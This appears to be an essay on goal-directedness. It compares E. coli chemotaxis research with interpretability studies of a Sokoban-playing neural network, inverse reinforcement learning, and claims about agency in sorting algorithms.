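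Selection explains the result without assuming that any cell was looking for another way to reach a goal. In each cycle, mutants that spread further contributed more of the next population. The researchers chose spreading as the measure of success, and selecting for it left most of the evolved lines growing more slowly than their parents. On the selected-effect view, the mutations in Tsr may now have a function they lacked when they first appeared, but this function comes from what the researchers selected for.

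The goal also does not predict which mutants will recover. Cells lacking both CheR and CheB initially spread slightly better than cells lacking only one of them, so they seemed closer to recovery. To the researchers' surprise, they did not improve at all. Any explanation will have to come from the details of the pathway, perhaps from a role that CheB still plays in cells lacking only CheR.

The experiment does count against relying on the known mechanism alone. Someone who knew every reaction in normal *E. coli* might well have concluded that a cell without CheR could never climb a gradient in liquid. The researchers learned otherwise because they treated chemotaxis as a task and asked which parts were necessary for it. To do that, they had to recognise chemotaxis when the usual mechanism was missing, and defining it as biased drift up a gradient was enough.

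### How well a cell climbs

We can also learn about a mechanism whose parts are already known by measuring how well it succeeds. Mattingly and colleagues (2021), in *Escherichia coli chemotaxis is information limited*, asked whether the cell climbs a gradient of attractant as fast as its information allows. They derived a limit on how fast a swimmer that runs and tumbles can climb, given how quickly it gains information about whether it is heading up the gradient. They then measured how fast swimming cells climbed. To estimate the information, they put fluorescent tags on CheY and CheZ and measured how strongly each cell's internal signal responded to attractant and how much it fluctuated on its own.

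In shallow gradients the cells gained only about 0.01 bits of information per second. With one bit, a cell could determine for certain whether it was going up or down the gradient. A hundredth of a bit is about as informative as a signal that is right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the cells climbed at more than half the highest speed that this amount of information allows.

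The result identifies sensing as the main limit on how fast a cell climbs, which a diagram of the pathway does not show. If a cell already climbs at more than half the limit, it could not double its speed by using the same information better. To climb several times faster, it would have to sense better. Mattingly and colleagues could locate the main limitation in this way only because they had specified what the information was for. A signal contains information about many things, and they counted only what was relevant to climbing.

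None of this required the cell to have a goal. The same limit would apply to a tiny robot that ran and tumbled, or to a cell whose ancestors had never gained anything from attractants. The researchers chose climbing speed as their performance measure. If they had chosen how well cells stay near a peak, the same pathway might have scored differently. Climbing probably did matter to the cell's ancestors, so the choice is not arbitrary, but the calculation does not depend on that.

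Celani and Vergassola (2010), in *Bacterial strategies for chemotaxis response*, calculated that the response of *E. coli* maximises its lowest nutrient uptake. They were trying to explain the form of the response, which experimenters had measured in the 1980s by giving cells fixed to glass a very brief pulse of attractant and recording the motor. For about one second the motor was more likely than usual to turn counterclockwise, and for the next three seconds it was less likely to, by an amount that roughly cancelled the first change. A cell with this response compares the last second with the three seconds before it. The molecular mechanism explains how the cell makes this comparison, but not why the comparison would be a good one.

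Celani and Vergassola judged each response by its lowest uptake across gradients, because the best response depends on the gradient. Mathematicians call this criterion maximin. Suppose one response brings in 10 units of nutrient in one gradient and 2 in another, while a second response brings in 6 and 5. If the two gradients are equally common, the first response is better on average, with 6 units against 5.5. Maximin still selects the second, because its lowest uptake is 5 units and the first's is 2.

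Celani and Vergassola found that, among the responses they considered, the maximin response closely resembled the one that experimenters had measured. It was also the only response that always did better than swimming without chemotaxis. To get this result, they had to choose nutrient uptake as the measure and the worst case as the way to combine environments. Someone who maximised the average would need to know how common each gradient is in nature, and might arrive at a different response.

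Their simulations give some reason to think the choice was more than a convenience. They let populations with different responses compete in a model of a chemostat, a vessel into which fresh medium flows while cells and used medium flow out. The maximin response emerged even though no one had programmed the cells to maximise anything. If natural populations went through something similar, the criterion would describe what selection favoured, and the response would have a function. This evidence depends on how realistic the simulated environments are, and biologists know little about the gradients that the ancestors of *E. coli* met. Even if the environments were perfectly realistic, the result would not show that a cell has the goal of securing the best worst case.

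### A biologist's defence, and some mistaken optima

In his essay *A Calculus of Purpose* (2004), the developmental biologist Arthur Lander defended asking what biological features are for. He wrote that any scientist asked why the sky is blue will answer with a mechanism, the scattering of light. But most people who ask why the eye has a lens want to hear that it focuses light. An account of how the lens forms in the embryo would be true but usually wouldn't answer their question. Lander thought biologists could ask about purposes because natural selection has kept most features of organisms for the useful things they do. He saw engineering ideas such as robustness as a way to make such questions precise for networks of molecules.

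Lander's defence of "purpose" fits how the research on chemotaxis went. Barkai and Leibler asked how adaptation could stay precise when protein levels vary, and that question led them to CheB's preference for active receptors. But by "purpose" Lander means function, and a lens or a stag's antlers can have a function without having a goal. Biologists can therefore accept his account of lenses and networks without deciding whether a bacterium has the goal of reaching food.

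Asking how something is useful can also lead biologists to a wrong answer, especially if they assume that evolution found the best solution. In 1957 Francis Crick, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel tried to work out how genes specify proteins. They knew that DNA has four kinds of base and that proteins contain 20 kinds of amino acid, and they supposed that each amino acid corresponds to a group of three bases. A cell that started reading one base too late would then misread everything. They reasoned that a well-designed code would prevent this by giving a meaning only to triplets that could never appear across the boundary between two adjacent meaningful triplets.

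Four bases make 64 triplets. A triplet such as AAA can't have a meaning in such a code, because two in a row would contain AAA at every starting point. This rules out four triplets. The other 60 fall into 20 groups of three, such as ABC, BCA and CAB, where the letters stand for any bases that are not all the same. Only one triplet in each group can have a meaning, since ABCABC also contains BCA and CAB. The code can therefore specify at most 20 amino acids, the number it needs to specify.

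Crick and his colleagues warned that their assumptions were too precarious to inspire much confidence, and their code turned out to be wrong. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added artificial RNA containing only one kind of base to an extract of *E. coli*, and the extract produced a chain of only one kind of amino acid. This showed that a triplet of three identical bases can code for an amino acid, which the proposed code had ruled out. The real code uses 61 of the 64 triplets for amino acids. Avoiding misreading is useful, but cells do it by starting at the right point. The proposed code's match with the number of amino acids, 20, was a coincidence.

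Something milder happened in chemotaxis. In 1977 Berg and Purcell calculated how accurately a cell can measure a concentration, given that molecules reach it at random. The smallest possible relative error is roughly:

error = 1/√(TcaD_a)

Here *T* is the time the cell spends measuring, *c* the concentration, *a* the radius of the cell and *D_a* the diffusion coefficient of the attractant. If *a* is 1 micrometre, *c* is 600 molecules per cubic micrometre (about one micromolar) and *D_a* is 1,000 square micrometres per second, the cell could measure the concentration to within about 0.13% in one second. Limits like this were the basis for their view that *E. coli* senses gradients about as well as physics allows.

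If Mattingly and colleagues are right that *E. coli* senses chemicals far less accurately than the random arrival of molecules allows, then something else mainly limits its accuracy. For decades, biologists had little reason to look for another limit because they assumed the cell was near the optimum. The calculation of that optimum is still useful because it gives the accuracy that any cell of that size could achieve, including one that natural selection never brought close to it. Mattingly and colleagues found the shortfall by comparing the cell with a limit of the same kind.

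## What the biological cases imply for AI systems whose workings are known

Biologists needed decades to find the parts of the chemotaxis pathway, whereas the developers of an AI system have all of its parts from the start. If knowing a system's mechanism ruled out goals, we might expect AI systems to have none. But people can mean at least three things when they call a system fully described, and they seldom say which.

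People who say that a neural network's workings are known may mean that they have every number. A network does a long series of simple calculations, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with the weights can reproduce everything the network does. It is harder to understand the algorithm, which means saying in a few steps what the arithmetic achieves. Barkai and Leibler did this for adaptation when they proposed that CheB works only on active receptors. People may also mean that they can predict what a change to the system will do. They have to make the prediction before testing the change, since anyone with the weights can alter one, run the network again and see what happens.

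Biologists understand the algorithm of chemotaxis well and can predict the effects of many changes, such as giving a cell extra CheR. They don't know the equivalent of an AI model's weights, such as the exact number of every molecule in a particular cell.

By contrast, the developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have every weight, but researchers can explain only fragments of what the models do. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) write that the algorithms explained so far in language models are simpler than the one they found in a much smaller game-playing network. A possible exception is a 2025 study of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which contains many explanations, but each is valid only for the prompt on which researchers tested it. The gap may have narrowed since.

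### A network that plays Sokoban

The smaller network is a better comparison with *E. coli*. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push every box in a walled grid onto a marked square, called a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced this kind of network in 2019, without building in a model of how each move changes the board. The network receives a picture of the board and chooses a direction. In training, it earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and lost 0.1 for every step.

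These networks play as if they planned ahead. For example, they solve more levels if they have extra time before the first move. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside the network, because a large stock of rules of thumb might produce the same play. They define planning as forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and being influenced by them when acting.

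They used linear probes, which are simple formulas for predicting some fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These predictions were far more accurate when based on the network's internal numbers than when based on the board alone. Together, the predictions from the internal numbers usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the network had more time.

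A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plans. They made 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which the player could push a box along a short or a long route. Without any changes, the network chose the short route. They then altered a layer by adding numbers that stood for "never" along the short route and a number that stood for a direction at the start of the long one. The network then moved the player along the long route in 90 to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, and pushed the box along it in 56 to 81%. Random changes of similar size worked about 30% of the time for the player and at most 32% for the box.

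Taufeeque and colleagues studied another network of this design and found the plan without probes. Its three layers contain 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that matches the board. They found that 59 of these channels hold routes. For instance, a high number on one square of a "right" channel means the player will push a box on that square to the right.

The network builds a route from both ends. It first marks possible moves next to the boxes and the targets. Small patterns of weights then extend these marks square by square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, favouring straight lines over turns. If a route runs into a wall, negative numbers appear there and spread back along the route, which erases its last few steps and lets another route grow. When there are two routes for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

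To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps, and the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 route channels chosen at random lowered it by 41.3%. They also used their account to improve the network, which had trained only on 10 by 10 grids. They reasoned that strengthening the weights that extend routes would keep longer plans stable, and after they multiplied those weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40 by 40 level. They still could not say what 21 of the channels do.

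Taufeeque and colleagues still use goal words, although they know so much of the mechanism. They call the network a mesa-optimizer, a 2019 term for an AI system that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning. They also compare the numbers in the route channels to a value function, which estimates how good an action is. For them, these words describe the part of the mechanism in which the network compares possible routes to a target and selects one.

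Researchers looked for an inner representation of the destination in *E. coli* and did not find one. The Sokoban network has several channels that mainly mark where the targets are, and others that store pushes the player has not yet made. Changing the stored pushes changes what the network does. Okasha thought goal-directed systems might share this kind of inner representation. In this case, learning the mechanism has strengthened the argument that the system has a goal.

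### A stand-in for the reward

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the trained network chooses shorter routes because they are ready first. The numbers in its route channels do not reflect a route's length, even though a player who finishes a level in 30 steps instead of 20 earns one point less. Suppose, for illustration, that a route grows by one square from each end on every pass through the network. A route of six squares joins up after three passes and a route of ten squares after five, by which time the shorter one may have suppressed it. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the network take the longer of two routes.

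The network had learned a stand-in for low cost. On ordinary levels, the first route to join up is generally also the cheaper one, just as more aspartate means more food for *E. coli*. When researchers separate the two, the network still takes the first route to join up and loses reward, much as *E. coli* uses energy climbing a gradient of MeAsp, which it cannot eat.

Unlike the bacterium, the network has a separate output that estimates the reward still to come, which helps to guide training. Taufeeque and colleagues think this output probably depends on a count of the squares in the plan, so something in the network seems to track how much a longer route reduces the reward, but it doesn't choose the route. Anyone looking for goals inside a network could be misled by such a number, and would have to change it and see whether the behaviour changes too.

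Taufeeque and colleagues call the mismatch benign, and it affects only how the boxes reach the targets. A mismatch about the destination would matter more. The network recognises targets as red squares, so if someone coloured a square red but gave no reward for a box on it, the network would presumably push a box there anyway. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the network's goal is red squares, boxes on real targets or reward, and its weights are consistent with all three.

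### Working backwards from behaviour

AI researchers also try to infer goals from behaviour without looking inside the system. In inverse reinforcement learning, they work out which rewards would make the observed behaviour the best choice. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because no other behaviour would earn more. Less trivial rewards can also be impossible to tell apart. Doubling every reward and cost in Sokoban, for example, would not change the best moves. Researchers therefore need interventions, or a further principle for choosing among rewards, such as a preference for simple ones.

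Abel and colleagues think the problem extends to agency in general. Following a 2009 account by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, they define an agent as a system that has a boundary, originates its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behavior to pursue them. They argue that deciding whether a system meets any of these conditions requires a prior choice. For example, without a principle that separates meaningful goals from meaningless ones, a rock could count as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They call the set of these choices a reference frame.

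Even in the Sokoban network, whether the agent plans depends on where we draw its boundary. The network's last stage reads the next move from a few channels and passes it on. If we treat the whole network as the agent, it plans, but if we treat only the last stage as the agent, the plan is part of its surroundings and it merely follows directions. We faced the same difficulty in choosing between a bacterium's receptors and the whole cell.

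Abel and colleagues are probably right that we have to choose a frame, but they go too far in calling the choice arbitrary. To explain why the player takes a long route after researchers alter the plan, we need a boundary that includes the plan. Someone who grounds goals in self-maintenance would add that a cell makes its own membrane, and that some conditions keep it alive while others kill it, regardless of who observes it. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that we could choose a frame by its predictive or explanatory power. They offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work.

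Other researchers have written algorithms to distinguish agents from non-agents and infer the agents' goals. McGregor and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw this distinction in principle, and point out that such algorithms rely on classes of agents and non-agents that are already well defined. Such an algorithm might still be useful for screening AI systems, but its results would depend on how someone had defined the classes.

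### Sorting programs

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, looked for goals in programs simple enough to have no hidden parts. They started from the finding that if researchers scramble a tadpole's facial features, the features move to roughly the right places as the tadpole becomes a frog. They modelled this as sorting numbers into order.

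In an ordinary sorting program, one controller moves all the numbers. Zhang and colleagues instead gave each number, which they called a cell, its own copy of a rule. In their version of bubble sort, a cell compares itself with a neighbour and swaps places if the two are in the wrong order. They also "froze" some cells so that they could not move. By "goal" they meant a state that a system can reach, at least to some extent, despite various obstacles. Sorted order is a goal in this sense because the cells reached it from random starting orders and came close to it when a few were frozen. With frozen cells, the cell-based versions ended with fewer errors than the ordinary programs.

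Zhang and colleagues make the bolder claim that the programs show "delayed gratification", temporarily moving away from the goal in order to make progress later. In bubble sort, their index of this behavior rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three, and it also rose in a version of insertion sort. They found this remarkable because no step in the code checks whether the sorting is going well.

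However, whether a step counts as backward depends on how we measure distance from the goal. Zhang and colleagues counted how many cells were larger than the cell to their left, with the first cell always counted as correct. In the array 2, 4, 1, 3, three of the four cells are correct. If the 4 and the 1 swap places, the result is 2, 1, 4, 3, and only two are correct, so the array seems to have moved away from sorted order. If we instead count all the pairs in the wrong order, the same swap moves the array closer to sorted order, from three such pairs (2 and 1, 4 and 1, 4 and 3) to two.

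In the cell versions of bubble and insertion sort, every swap exchanges two neighbours that are in the wrong order, which reduces the total number of out-of-order pairs by exactly one. Measured by that total, the programs never move away from the goal, whether or not any cells are frozen. The index used as the first measure does rise, but this is weak evidence that anything delays a reward.

Zhang and colleagues also mixed cells that followed different rules, and found that cells with the same rule tended to cluster partway through the sort. When they mixed bubble sort with selection sort, the share of neighbours with the same rule peaked at 72%. The effect was modest, since the share peaked at 65% in a control where the labels differed but the rules were identical. They acknowledge that the clustering might arise because some rules move cells into position faster. They also write that such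 behaviour can "aim for a specific parameter value", but their evidence does not establish this. To test it, they would need to break up the clusters midway and see whether the same degree of clustering returned.

*Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, a forum post inspired by Brett Hall's podcast, objects that a program in which every element follows its own rule is a system of many interacting agents rather than the original algorithm. People have known since Conway's Game of Life that simple local rules can produce complex patterns. This is a fair reply to the clustering result, which requires elements with different rules. It is a weaker reply to delayed gratification, which Zhang and colleagues also found in the ordinary programs.

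In *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) have since proposed a more general measure, which defines biological intelligence by how efficiently a system searches a space of possible solutions. They hope this will resolve what they call the "cognition wars" over whether simple living things think. Somebody still has to specify the problem, and the four numbers above show how much can depend on that.

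### Training, survival and usefulness

People who judge goals by persistence and plasticity need only observe behaviour, so they can apply their view to a language model as easily as to a sorting program. The sorting programs do well by this standard, and so does the Sokoban network. Bush and colleagues report that the network can adapt its plans when walls appear or disappear, or when a level has more boxes than any in its training. People who require an inner representation of the goal would have to make an odd distinction between selection sort, in which each cell stores a target position, and bubble sort, in which cells store no such target, even though both programs put the numbers in order.

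Whether the selected-effect view applies to a trained network depends on whether training is a kind of selection. Natural selection requires a population whose members vary and reproduce. The Sokoban network did not reproduce. During its two billion steps of training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusted its weights to make better-rewarded moves more likely. A strict selected-effect theorist could therefore deny that the network's parts have selected-effect functions.

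But Wright's older formula, that a thing is there because of what it does, fits quite well. The patterns that extend routes are in the network because extending routes led to reward. The formula also lets us identify malfunctions. When Taufeeque and colleagues changed the negative numbers at a wall to positive ones, the network planned a route straight through it. We can call that a failure because training probably kept the negative numbers because they prevented such plans. A network that had the same weights by chance would have no such history, like the bacterium assembled in a flask.

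Training does not settle which goal to choose, though. It favoured recognising red squares, getting boxes onto targets and earning reward, because these went together on the training levels. Selection favoured a similar chain in *E. coli*, from getting more aspartate to leaving more descendants.

On the self-maintenance view, current networks have no goals of their own. Solving a puzzle doesn't repair the computer or pay for its electricity, and failing to solve one doesn't harm the network. People keep the hardware running for their own purposes, as they do with a thermostat. There would be a stronger case for attributing goals to a system that earned money and spent it on its own computing, at least if it also made and repaired some of its own parts.

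If goals are projections or shorthand, goal talk should be judged by its usefulness. It saves little effort with *E. coli* but a great deal in Sokoban, where someone who knows that the player is taking the left-hand box to the top target can predict many moves without looking at any of the 59 route channels. Still, goal talk would not have revealed that the network favours whichever route joins up first. Zhang and colleagues argue that people who underestimate a system's agency may miss what it can do, and those who overestimate it work less efficiently.

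### Where the precedent runs out

When biologists disagree about a bacterium's goal, they can ask what helped its ancestors and what keeps it alive. Those questions don't always give a single answer, but they rule out many possible goals, such as *E. coli* swimming in order to stir the water.

The historical evidence is in some ways better for a trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues know every reward used in training and can look up the 900,000 levels, whereas biologists know little about the gradients that the ancestors of *E. coli* met. But the network has no equivalent of survival. A bacterium that fails to feed for long enough stops growing, whatever we call its goal, and this gives us a reason to care about the difference between food and MeAsp. The network isn't harmed by reaching a square that gives no reward, so if we say it has failed there, we are relying on what its trainers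 wanted.

Language models differ more from the biological cases because, unlike *E. coli*, they respond to instructions. A user can ask the same model to write a poem and then to find a fault in a program, so part of what it works towards may come from the request. Even a complete record of its training might therefore not reveal what it is working towards in a given conversation. Tests like those on the Sokoban network could help, but researchers would first have to find a plan in the model that they could read and alter.
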